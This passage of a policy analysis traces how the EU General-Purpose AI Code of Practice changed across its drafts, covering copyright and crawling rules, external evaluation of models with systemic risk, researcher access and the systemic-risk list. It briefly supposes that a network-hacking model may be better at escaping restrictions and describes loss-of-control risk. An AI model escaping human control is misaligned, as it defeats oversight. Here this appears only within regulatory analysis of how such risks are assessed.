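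The final text is stricter than the two drafts before it on sites that a court or authority has named for infringing copyright. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to exclude these sites from web crawling, but in the final text signatories commit to excluding them. The Chairs also removed the condition that a site must have no substantial legitimate uses. A site must now infringe copyright "persistently and repeatedly" on a commercial scale, so one with some lawful content can qualify.

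### Robots.txt and other rights reservations

The duty to obey robots.txt hardly changed. Bristows called the protocol an "architectural courtesy", since a crawler can ignore it, so a firm commitment to follow it was useful to publishers from the start. The only notable softening came in the final text, which requires signatories to follow a future version only if the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains the standard, shows that AI developers and rightsholders can implement it.

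Authors, publishers and Communia raised the more basic objection that a website owner cannot use robots.txt to refuse AI training in general and has to name each crawler instead. Authors whose work appears on other people's websites cannot use it at all, and it is of limited use for music and film, which people mostly reach through platforms. These rightsholders cared most about how far developers had to respect other signals, such as a reservation in a file's metadata.

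The first three drafts asked developers for best efforts on rights reservations. Communia reports that the Chair defended this throughout by saying that robots.txt was the only international standard available. Communia and the rightsholders replied that the Code should commit developers in advance to any standard that emerged. The Copyright Directive supported their position, because its text and data mining exception does not apply to a work that a rightsholder has validly reserved, whatever efforts the developer makes. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* pointed out that a signatory training in the EU could therefore comply with the third draft and still infringe copyright.

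In the final text, the Chairs removed "best efforts". Signatories now commit to identify and comply with other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards organisation has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" after discussions at EU level. This was the clearest success of the rightsholders' campaign, and Communia claimed that this answered its own calls. The change was also contrary to Google's request for a "reasonable efforts" limit on copyright duties.

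The immediate effect was probably small. If the Chair was right that no other international standard existed, signatories had little more than robots.txt to obey when the Code appeared, and the second test gives developers a say in whether a protocol is generally agreed. The final text also does not commit signatories to look for reservations written in ordinary language, though it leaves them valid in law. Bristows notes that a Hamburg court had suggested that a website's terms of use might count as machine-readable.

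Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google still warned of "departures from EU copyright law" when it announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. The duty to respect other protocols is not much of a departure, since the Directive already allows rightsholders to reserve their works in any appropriate manner.

From the second draft in December 2024 on, the Chairs only encouraged two related measures that the first draft had required. Under the first draft, all but small and medium-sized signatories had to join talks on new standards if the Commission invited them. Signatories with a search engine also had to make sure that a website blocking crawlers through robots.txt did not become harder to find. This mattered to publishers, who might otherwise accept AI training for fear of losing readers from Google.

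### Published information and complaints

The first draft contained a general promise of "adequate transparency" about copyright compliance. The second draft introduced a commitment to publish a summary of the provider's copyright policy. Less than three months later, the third draft reduced this commitment to an encouragement, and it remained one in the final text.

The first two drafts required signatories to publish the names of their crawlers and explain how these handled robots.txt. Publishers need the names to block the crawlers. The third draft required only reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders obtain such information, "for example" by publishing it, so a company could have answered individual requests instead.

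Communia wrote that the final version kept this approach and dropped "all public disclosure commitments". The final text did drop the commitment to publish a policy summary, but it still includes one to publish information about crawlers. In Measure 1.3, signatories commit to informing rightsholders "by making public such information" and by offering automatic notice of updates. The Chairs restored this duty to publish by removing the words "for example".

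The first draft required developers to keep records of their data sources and of their permissions to use protected works, and to show these records to the AI Office on request. This duty was dropped from the copyright measures in December 2024 and not restored. In the example, it would have let the AI Office find out directly where the developer's books came from.

The first draft only encouraged signatories to accept copyright complaints. The second let rightsholders complain about the unauthorised use of specific works, but exempted small and medium-sized companies from receiving such complaints. The third draft removed that exemption but limited complaints to breaches of the Code's copyright commitments. It also let companies refuse complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive.

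The final text kept the narrower scope for complaints but improved the procedure. Signatories must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. This is of limited help to an author whose book was in the purchased dataset. The Code contains no commitment about such datasets, so the author would struggle to identify a commitment that the developer had broken.

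### Infringing output

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from works in their training data. One measure in the first draft encouraged providers to supply a model only to companies that promised by contract to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. Communia reports that both developers and civil society groups opposed the measure, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy only from model providers. It adds that similar output may be lawful, for example as a parody, and that open-source developers could not police their users.

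The second draft replaced this with two measures. Under Measure 2.9, providers would make best efforts to prevent overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to its training data that it performs badly on other data. Under Measure 2.10, their terms and conditions would prohibit copyright-infringing uses of the model.

In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard kept the ban on infringing uses in nearly the same words and added an exemption for open-source models. They softened the measure on overfitting, so that providers would make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorised protected works to the point of "repeatedly" producing infringing output. Some descriptions of the draft confuse the two measures and say that a softer duty replaced the ban.

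Large developers had argued that "overfitting" was too vague and that a model needs some of it to perform well, according to Wolters Kluwer. Their objection to the term had merit, because a model can perform well on new material and still recite a famous poem that appeared thousands of times in its training data. "Memorisation" describes the problem more accurately. A better term did not require a lower standard, but the third draft reduced the commitment from best efforts to reasonable efforts and no longer covered a model that infringed only once.

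The Chairs reversed much of this in July. According to Communia, the Chair had explained that memorisation was a technical term without a legal definition. Under the final text, signatories must implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent a model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner, whereas under the third draft they only had to make efforts. The final text also drops the word "repeatedly". A company could use a filter for this, as Communia had feared. The measure covers only infringing copies, but a filter may not reliably distinguish these from lawful quotation.

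Providers of open-source models lost their complete exemption from the measure on infringing uses. They cannot ban particular uses and still offer a free and open licence, so the final text requires them to warn users in the model's documentation instead.

### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so EU law governs copying in the EU, while American law normally applies when a developer copies books onto a server in California. To prevent developers from avoiding Article 53 of the AI Act by training elsewhere, Recital 106 states that providers selling models in the EU should have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which they do the copying for training. Otherwise, a company could gain an advantage over European competitors by training under laxer rules.

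The first and second drafts repeated this wording in their recitals. Google wanted the Code to have no effects outside the EU, and Microsoft wanted the Chairs to rely on articles rather than recitals. Wolters Kluwer's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) mentioned uncertainty about how the Act's wider reach would work in practice, because copyright is territorial.

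Article 53 requires any provider that places a model on the EU market to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, but it does not specify where the copying has to take place. This could mean that the policy need only cover acts that EU copyright law governs, or that providers must apply EU standards to all the training behind such a model. Recital 106 supports the second reading without contradicting the article, though it cannot create a duty by itself.

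The third draft left out the wording from Recital 106, and the final text did not restore it. Instead, the final text makes signatories responsible for checking their policies against national law before they copy anything "in the territory of the relevant Member State". The Chairs had no power to change the Act by leaving a recital out of the Code, though Google and Microsoft could still see the change as a success. The measures on crawling still apply to the training of any model that a signatory places on the EU market, so a signatory's crawler has to obey robots.txt whether it runs inside or outside the EU.

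The omission matters more where the Code has no specific measure. If the developer in the example copied the purchased books and the pirate library in the United States, EU copyright law would probably not govern the copying, so the Code's reminder that copyright law still applies would be of little use to the authors. The AI Office could still ask whether the developer's policy met Article 53, but it would have to rely on the AI Act and its Recital 106, because the final text has no measure against either kind of copying.

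## External evaluation from the first draft to the final text

External evaluation means testing or risk assessment of a model by people independent of its provider. The Code requires it only for models with systemic risk, and both Google and Microsoft objected to parts of this requirement. The Chairs narrowed the requirement in December 2024, broadened it in March 2025 and narrowed it again in July, but the final text still requires outside testing of a model that poses a new danger.

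To compare the texts, suppose a large provider is about to release two models. The first, a hacking model, can break into well-defended computer networks in ways that no model on the market can. The second, a budget model, is a cheaper version of one the provider already sells, with the same or slightly weaker abilities.

### The first draft

Under Sub-Measure 17.1, signatories would have ensured "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". The sub-measure had no exceptions, so both models would have needed some outside testing. But the Chairs did not define "sufficient", and they wrote that independent assessment mattered especially at high levels of severity, so the provider could have argued that a very light test was enough for the budget model.

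The Chairs were unsure about the measure. In the text below it, they asked when outside assessment before release was appropriate, when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who should count as a suitable evaluator given how immature the industry was.

The Decoder's news article on the draft, *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for external testing. Recital 114 refers only to adversarial testing of models, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Decoder called the proposal a significant tightening of the Act and asked whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models.

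Other parts of the draft made the testing look like a step toward licensing. Providers would send the AI Office their safety report on a model before they decided to release it, and would describe when release decisions needed input or authorisation from outsiders, including the Office. The draft gave the Office no veto, but a company could reasonably wonder what would happen if the Office received the report early, tested the model, and disliked the results.

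### The second draft's two conditions

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs replaced the general duty with a procedure. Under Measure 16.1, a provider would go through these steps for each systemic risk it had identified:

1. It asks whether it has sufficient evidence that the model adds no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market.
2. It asks whether it has the expertise and information to assess the risk itself. For some risks it may not, because the assessment requires information that is sensitive for national security.
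3. If the answer to either question is no, it looks for a qualified external assessor, and starts early.
4. If it finds one, the assessor carries out the relevant parts of the risk assessment before release. The results go into the Model Report, the document in which a provider sets out a model's risks and what it did about them.
5. If a good-faith search fails, the provider relies on its own assessment and explains in the Model Report why there was no external one.

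The hacking model would have needed an outside assessor for the risk of cyberattacks, however good the provider's own security team was, because the capability was new. It would not have needed one for the risk of biological weapons if the provider could show that the model was no more useful for making them than existing models.

The budget model would probably have needed no outside assessment, because the Chairs accepted similarity to an existing model as evidence. The two models' architecture, training, data, capabilities, safeguards and intended use had to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect very similar risks. Providers could not easily establish what most researchers would expect, but they could ask the AI Office if in doubt. Even if the models were similar, the provider would have had to look for an outside assessor for nuclear risks if it lacked the information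 to assess them.

The Chairs explained the change in a note below the measure, which records pressure from both sides. Some stakeholders had asked for stricter requirements than the first draft's, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers in particular said that there were still few assessors and that the assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders continued to insist on mandatory testing before release.

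The Chairs answered the fear of pre-approval by pointing out that the external results would go into a Model Report that was due only at release. Providers could also reject an assessor's recommendations, as long as they recorded the disagreement in the report. To address the shortage of assessors, the Chairs offered the exception for providers that searched for an assessor and failed to find one, and did not require assessors to be based in the EU. They hoped that governments and assessors in different countries might recognise each other's results, which would save a provider from repeating tests for several authorities.

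Providers had therefore won significant concessions by December, two months before Google asked the German finance ministry to oppose mandatory third-party assessments. But they did not get their main request, since a signatory that met either condition had to use an assessor if it could find one.

### The third draft's broader duty

Measure II.11.1 of the third draft required external assessment of every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the model qualified for an exemption. This was less of a reversal in practice than it appears, because the second draft also required an outside assessor whenever a provider lacked evidence that its model added no risk. The more important changes were to the evidence a provider could use and the number of risks the assessors had to cover.

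The main exemption was for a model "similarly safe as or safer than" another model on the market. It applied only if the provider foresaw no new way for its model to cause serious harm. The model could not have additional capabilities, handle additional kinds of input and output, or score higher than the comparison model on the relevant benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The comparison model had to have met the Code's risk criteria or been on the market before 2 May 2025, and nobody could have shown that it had serious safety flaws.

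The provider also had to know a lot about the comparison model, including its architecture and safeguards. The Chairs assumed that a provider would have this knowledge of its own models and of fully open-source ones. It was unlikely to have it for a rival's closed model, although under the second draft it could have tried to argue from tests of such a model. This favoured established companies, because a newcomer's first model would usually have needed outside assessment even if it was weaker than every model its competitors sold.

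A separate exemption covered "safely derived" models, which a provider makes directly from a safe model, for example by compressing it or training it a little further. The Chairs warned that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback.

The budget model would have qualified for one of the two exemptions. Its provider would not have needed outside assessment even of risks it could not assess properly itself, because the Chairs had dropped lack of expertise as a separate reason for bringing in outside assessors. In this respect, the third draft was less strict than the second.

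It was much stricter on the hacking model. The exemption for similar safety applied to the model as a whole, so a model with one new capability lost it for every risk. The provider would have had to find outside assessors for cyberattacks, and also for biological weapons and harmful manipulation, even if the model was no more dangerous than its predecessor in those last two areas. That seems a poor use of scarce assessors. The effect may not have been deliberate, since the Chairs presented the new wording on similarity as a clarification that stakeholders had requested.

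The Chairs also made concessions to providers. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, to give companies time to find assessors. Assessors who needed commercially confidential information had to agree to protect it, and a provider could reject any who refused, even if that left it without an assessor. The Chairs stressed that the AI Office would not necessarily have any role in assessing a model before release, and that each provider could choose among qualified assessors.

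A failed search for an external assessor, however, had more serious consequences in the March draft. Under the December draft, the provider could fall back on its internal assessment and explain itself. Under the March draft, it also had to count the missing external assessment as a source of additional risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. This could in theory change the decision for a model close to the limit of acceptable risk, but the provider set that limit itself and judged how much the missing assessment mattered.

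Stakeholders had complained that the second draft did not explain what made an assessor qualified, so the Chairs added criteria. An evaluation team now needed several members who had a relevant PhD or equivalent record, had developed a published or widely used evaluation, or had three years' experience in a relevant field. The Chairs suggested that 20 business days would be enough for most assessments. Where necessary, assessors would get a version of the model without its safeguards, or access to its internal workings, but providers were to give the lowest level of access that allowed rigorous work.

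### The final text's narrower test

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the part of the final text on systemic risk, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept the default from March. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories ensure that qualified external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. They may skip external evaluation only if the model is "similarly safe or safer", or if they search early but fail to appoint anyone.

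The largest concession was that the exemption for similar models again applies to one risk at a time. The hacking model needs external evaluation for cyberattacks. It probably also needs external evaluation for loss of control (the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down), because a model that can break into networks may be better at escaping restrictions. The provider can rely on its own tests for biological weapons if nothing about the model makes that risk materially worse. The budget model needs no external evaluation if it meets the exemption's conditions for every risk.

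Samwald and colleagues also reduced the role of external evaluators. In the third draft, external evaluators would have carried out risk assessments "including model evaluations", while in the final text they carry out only the evaluations. They test what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack. They don't have to check the provider's estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, or its judgment that the risk is acceptable. This reduction matters because two companies could agree on a test result and still disagree widely about the danger.

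The conditions for similar safety also became looser. The March draft required the new model's scores to be equal to or lower than the reference model's, while the final text lets the provider disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Any model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's risk process, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

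A provider might therefore improve a model in many small, exempt steps and end up with a far more capable model that no outsider had tested before release. A newer reference model must have completed the full risk process, but it is unclear whether a model that was itself exempt from external evaluation can count. The Code offers some protection against this by requiring the provider to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in the Model Report. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

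Other changes made the duty stricter in some ways and looser in others. The final text dropped the start date of 2 November, so the duty had no grace period of its own. The public call that the Code gives as an example of a proper search grew from two weeks to 20 business days. The qualifications for evaluators became "indicative", and in a young field, experience in a related one can replace the three years. The text now describes 20 business days of testing as "appropriate for most systemic risks", which is firmer than the suggestion in March. A provider that started looking for evaluators only after finishing its model might need eight weeks for the search and the tests, but could avoid most of the delay by searching during training.

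### Access after release

The texts also differ on what outside researchers may do once a model is on sale:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All, as appropriate | All | All | All except similarly safe ones |
| Access | "Sufficient", as an example | Released model, "non-restrictive" | Released model and versions without certain safeguards | Most capable released version and the one with the fewest safeguards |
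| Cost to researchers | Not specified | Not specified | Free credits for non-commercial research | Free |
| Deadline for giving access | None | 30 days | None | None |
| Longest normal wait before publication | Not specified | 60 days | 30 days | 30 business days |
| Release that replaces special access | Not specified | Free and open-source | Fully open-source | Model weights available for download |

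All four texts mention protection from retaliation, but the first draft includes it only as an example. In Measure 16.2 of the second draft, the Chairs called this a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish researchers who test a model in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers need one because looking for dangerous behaviour can mean trying to break a model's safeguards, and a company might otherwise close their account or sue them for it. The protection covered publishing findings if the researchers followed a responsible disclosure procedure, which gives the company time to fix a problem before others can exploit it.

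The second draft included deadlines for access and publication only as potential performance indicators, and the Chairs removed all such indicators in March. They added a shorter limit on publication delays to Measure II.11.2 but did not replace the deadline for access. Under the final text, a provider must publish criteria for choosing evaluators and admit an "adequate number" of them, but no specific rule sets a deadline for answering applications.

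Researchers gained more than they lost in the third draft. For the first time, they could expect access to versions of a model without certain safeguards. A released model may refuse to help with an attack even though it is able to, so testing only that version can understate its capabilities. The final text adds access to the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer), if it has one.

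The final text removed other protections for outside researchers. The exemption for similarly safe models now also applies after release, so they have no assured access to the budget model. This is harder to justify than the exemption before release, because exploratory research is partly meant to find risks the provider did not foresee when it decided two models were alike. Providers may also store and analyse the researchers' results to assess and reduce risk, which would have required express permission under the third draft. They still need permission to train their models on the tests.

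These measures met less resistance than those on testing before release. The Chairs reported in December that few respondents had objected to the first version. Some stakeholders later objected to "non-restrictive" access, and the Chairs replied in the third draft that access through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model, would be enough.

### Whether the Act leaves the choice to providers

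In April 2025, Microsoft still regarded external assessment as mandatory under the draft. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the Chairs to encourage such assessment before and after release instead of requiring it. It argued that Recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate".

The recital mentions both kinds of testing but does not specify who decides which is appropriate. If providers could always decide for themselves, the words "as appropriate" would add very little. The Chairs took the recital to mean that external testing is appropriate only in some cases, and used the Code to identify those cases. Article 56 supports this approach, since it leaves the procedures for assessing systemic risks to a code.

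Microsoft's reading is also possible, but a recital can neither give providers a right nor impose a duty on them. Microsoft itself had asked the Chairs in February to rely on articles for copyright. The relevant article for evaluations, Article 55, does not specify who should carry them out.

The objection that the Code exceeded the Act is therefore strongest against the first draft, which required outside testing of every model, and against the third draft's requirement that outsiders assess risks a new model had not increased. It is much weaker against the final text, because a voluntary code can reasonably require more than internal testing when a model has a new and dangerous capability.

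Microsoft proposed encouraging external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified assessor could be found. These conditions look much like those in the second draft, but that draft required either additional risk or a lack of expertise, whereas Microsoft required both. A company with a strong security team would never have met Microsoft's conditions for the hacking model, and a company that did meet them could still have ignored the encouragement.

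### Scarce assessors and self-grading

Microsoft also argued that there were few expert assessors, that the science of evaluation was young, and that nobody yet had well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. A bad test can do harm by giving people unfounded reassurance or by taking staff away from improving safeguards. But from the second draft on, a provider that had searched properly for an external assessor and found none could still release its model. The shortage of assessors is a good argument for that exception, and a weaker one for making external evaluation optional altogether.

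*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position paper published by the policy organisation Interface nine days after the third draft, proposed a stricter rule: external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Under this rule, even the budget model would have needed an assessor. Soder and Oueslati argued that a firm requirement would give new evaluation companies the certainty to enter the market, which would increase capacity and reduce costs.

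That is plausible, but guaranteed demand might also attract poor evaluators while buyers still have trouble telling them from good ones. To ensure quality, Soder and Oueslati called on the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme. The final text did not create one, and it dropped the third draft's option of using assessors that the AI Office had recognised. Its example of a 20-business-day call does match the search length they had proposed.

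Soder and Oueslati's best argument concerned conflicts of interest. An evaluator has great freedom in choosing the method, and they wrote that without outsiders, providers would write their own tests and grade themselves. A tester who gives a model only a few attempts at a hacking task, or poor instructions, will probably conclude that it is less dangerous than it is. Staff at a company that has already announced a release date may have little incentive to try harder. Microsoft's paper did not answer this argument.

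Soder and Oueslati's precedents are less convincing. They noted that EU law requires outside assessment of products such as syringes and boilers, and yearly external scrutiny of the largest online platforms. But the legislature put those requirements into binding law, whereas the AI Act mentions external testing of these models in a recital. The comparisons are good reasons to want a similar rule for AI models, but they do not show that the Act already contains one. Among the scandals the two listed, Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. This is better evidence for requiring real independence than for simply hiring outsiders. Under the final text, evaluators must not depend financially on the provider, although the provider still selects them.

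Soder and Oueslati also expected external assessments to help small companies that build products on other firms' models. A start-up usually has to accept a large developer's terms, whereas a carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers. How much the final text helps such a start-up depends on what providers publish. The text requires them to give the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, but to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

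The final text gives little basis for the fear of pre-approval, since neither the evaluators nor the AI Office has to approve a release. The provider describes in the Model Report whether and how the evaluators influenced its decision, and the AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The lack of an approval requirement also limits what external evaluation can achieve, because a provider may disagree with a critical evaluation of the hacking model and release the model anyway. It would then have to explain to the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable, and include the critical evaluation as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

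## March 2025: changes to the risk list, performance indicators and disclosure

In the third draft, the Chairs removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of systemic risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess. The list matters because outside assessors and a provider's own staff only have to examine the systemic risks that the provider has identified. The Chairs also removed the performance indicators, narrowed the duty to publish safety documents and shortened the model documentation, but they made the rules on serious incidents stricter.

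### From six risks to four

The law firm Latham & Watkins summarised the first draft's list as six types of risk: cyber offences, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Providers had to draw on this list when assessing their models.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divided the risks into two groups. It committed providers to treating five "selected" risks as systemic. The draft was inconsistent about the second group, called additional risks. One passage committed providers to "considering" these risks, while another only encouraged providers to do so. The third draft cut the first group to four and moved discrimination to the second.

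| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
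| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Mandatory | Optional unless it meets two conditions | Provider must consider whether it is systemic |
| Privacy infringements | Not among the six | Additional | Optional unless they meet two conditions | Provider must consider whether they are systemic |

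Suppose a recruitment company builds software on a large language model, and the software gives lower ratings to applicants with foreign names. The second draft's description of discrimination fitted this case well, because its first example was the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems". The model's provider would have had to analyse how the model could cause such discrimination on a large scale and define a level of risk it considered unacceptable. The description did not cover an employer who deliberately misused the model to exclude people.

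The Chairs also rewrote the item on manipulation. The December version referred to "risks to fundamental rights or democratic values" and gave large-scale election interference as an example. The March version referred instead to distorting people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. Election interference could still qualify, but the draft no longer mentioned it. The new description included exploiting people "based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity, so the mandatory list still covered a small part of what the discrimination item had covered.

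Google had asked in February for a list limited to risks that providers can mitigate in the model itself, and Microsoft had wanted the whole Code to cover only the model layer. Removing discrimination from the list was consistent with both requests, because much of the harm depends on how other companies use a model.

### When a provider still had to assess an optional risk

Under Measure II.3.1 of the third draft, a provider had to assess a risk in the second group if it was reasonably foreseeable that the model would pose it as a systemic risk and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The draft called this group "other types of risks for potential consideration", and the Chairs' explanatory note described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Both descriptions suggest, contrary to the measure, that providers could ignore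 the group.

The second condition is hard for discrimination to meet. The provider in the recruitment example could have pointed out that older and weaker models also rate foreign names lower, and concluded that the problem is not specific to the most capable models. The Code would then not have required the provider to assess it.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research that weakens this argument. In that research, larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of an American dialect, even though they understood the dialect better. If a bias gets worse as models become more capable, it is at least partly connected to their capabilities. Better models are also more useful to employers, so the same bias can affect more people.

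A provider that selected discrimination as a risk would have had an easier task than under the second draft, because the Chairs made risk tiers (the levels at which a provider has to take specified precautions) mandatory only for the four listed risks. They explained that tiers might not suit other risks. Providers also had to document their selection of risks in the Model Report, so the AI Office could have seen if a provider had left out discrimination and asked why.

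### The negotiators' letter

The change angered the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 25 March that they had written to the European Commission. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

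Eight people signed the letter: five sitting members of the European Parliament, two former members, and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister who had negotiated for the member states. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* left out Artigas and counted seven MEPs, which is correct only if the two former members are included.

Benifei and colleagues accused the Chairs of confusing which models fall under the strict rules with which risks their providers must assess. A model can fall under the rules because of its capabilities or through a Commission decision that takes account of its reach, such as its number of users. They argued that once a model is covered, its provider must assess every kind of risk the Act names, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which they read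 as requiring no further test of severity once a platform is large enough.

The letter quoted the part of the Act's definition of systemic risk that lists fundamental rights and society as a whole, but left out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Those words are part of the definition, not just of the test for which models to regulate, so the Chairs had a legal basis for requiring a connection to capabilities. However, a very strict version of that requirement would make little sense for a model that the Commission had designated because of its reach, since its provider might have few risks left to assess.

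The letter made a stronger case that fundamental rights belong in the assessment. The definition includes them, and Recital 110 mentions discriminatory content and "harmful bias and discrimination". If the Code had made assessing these risks voluntary in every case, it would have conflicted with Article 55. In support, the negotiators cited a Court of Justice ruling that only the legislature can set the essential rules of an EU law. Their argument resembles Martin Ebers's argument that the Code could not add duties to the Act, but they used it to oppose removing duties.

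"Entirely voluntary" was an exaggeration, given the two conditions in Measure II.3.1. The letter also did little to show how much had changed since December, when privacy and most other fundamental-rights risks were already outside the mandatory group. But the negotiators' reading of the third draft was understandable, since the Chairs had written that providers "may choose" to assess such risks.

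Some press reports overstated the change. Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) repeated a claim by the newspaper de Volkskrant that companies would no longer have to test their systems for discriminatory or racist content. The second draft had covered only large-scale illegal discrimination and had expressly excluded lawful expression. Dutch News also quoted Kim van Sparrentak, one of the signatories, who objected to "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria". This criticism is more accurate, because a duty remained but was hard to trigger.

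### Models, products and other laws

The Chairs replied in the third draft that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed" by the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

This works fairly well for the recruitment example. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act, so the company selling it has duties of its own. That company can also test the software on realistic applications, whereas the model's provider may not know what instructions the software contains or how much weight a recruiter gives to its ratings. The same model might treat applicants fairly in one product and unfairly in another, so a single discrimination score for the model would be hard to interpret.

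But the recruitment company probably cannot retrain the model or find out why it prefers some names. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that existing digital laws do not deal with fundamental-rights risks from the models themselves. If a hundred companies build on one biased model, each has to discover and work around the same fault. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines in her response to the third draft. She said that regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains it, and that the Code provides similar assurance for the models at the core of thousands of applications.

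The comparison supports testing models for faults that reappear in many products, but is less convincing for faults that appear only in particular products. Discrimination can be either kind. The provider could sensibly look for general patterns of bias, while the recruitment company checks what happens to real applicants. The other laws are therefore a good reason to limit the provider's duty, but a weaker reason to remove discrimination from the list.

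The claim that providers cannot assess discrimination is also hard to reconcile with the second draft. The Chairs had published the considerations they used to choose the five selected risks, including whether providers could meaningfully assess a risk and whether anyone had shown this was possible. Discrimination was one of the five. The Chairs removed both considerations from the third draft, saying that these might change and depend on the company.

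Civil society groups also objected, in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), that leaving such risks off the list "misleads" providers about their models and their duties. The letter referred to an explainer in which the Chairs cited safety frameworks written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The complaint has some merit, because a company reading the third draft would naturally spend most of its effort on the four listed risks. Company frameworks help show what providers can already assess, but they are poor evidence of what the Act requires, since a company can leave out a risk it has simply not chosen to study.

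### The list in the final text

Samwald and colleagues did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list, but they made it harder for providers to ignore. Besides assessing the four specified risks, a provider must now list other potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It must base this list on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. It then analyses the characteristics of each risk and decides which are systemic.

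The provider in the recruitment example therefore has to consider discrimination, which it might have treated as optional from the start under the third draft. It may still conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, but it must then be able to show the AI Office, on request, the key decisions in its risk assessment. The negotiators get much of what they asked for on procedure, but the provider still largely decides the result.

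The final text also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples. The item on manipulation again mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues listed capabilities that could lead to "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the possible causes of systemic risks.

In December, the AI Office suggested that parts of the risk list might fit better in guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for companies that sign the Code and those that do not. The list stayed in the Code, and the final text requires signatories to interpret it in line with any guidance from the Office.

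### Performance indicators

The second draft had three levels: commitments, measures, and key performance indicators (KPIs) for checking whether a company had carried out the measures. The Chairs described the indicators as preliminary. In the third draft they removed all the indicators and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final text, which has none. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

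The loss of many of the indicators mattered little. One measured the percentage of commitments for which a company's Framework described a procedure, with a target of 100%. This only restated the underlying measure as a number, and a company could have reached the target however vague its procedures were.

Other indicators were more substantive. Under two of them, every six months providers would have repeated all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those relevant to lower tiers. The Chairs also dropped the six-month cycle from the measure itself, replacing it with more flexible triggers so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work". This cycle was separate from the six-monthly check on a company's own procedures, but Microsoft's argument against that check also applied to it.

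The final text nevertheless requires a provider to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, based on a full risk assessment. The provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. It does not have to send the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. These exceptions address the complaint about redundant paperwork better than abandoning fixed dates would have.

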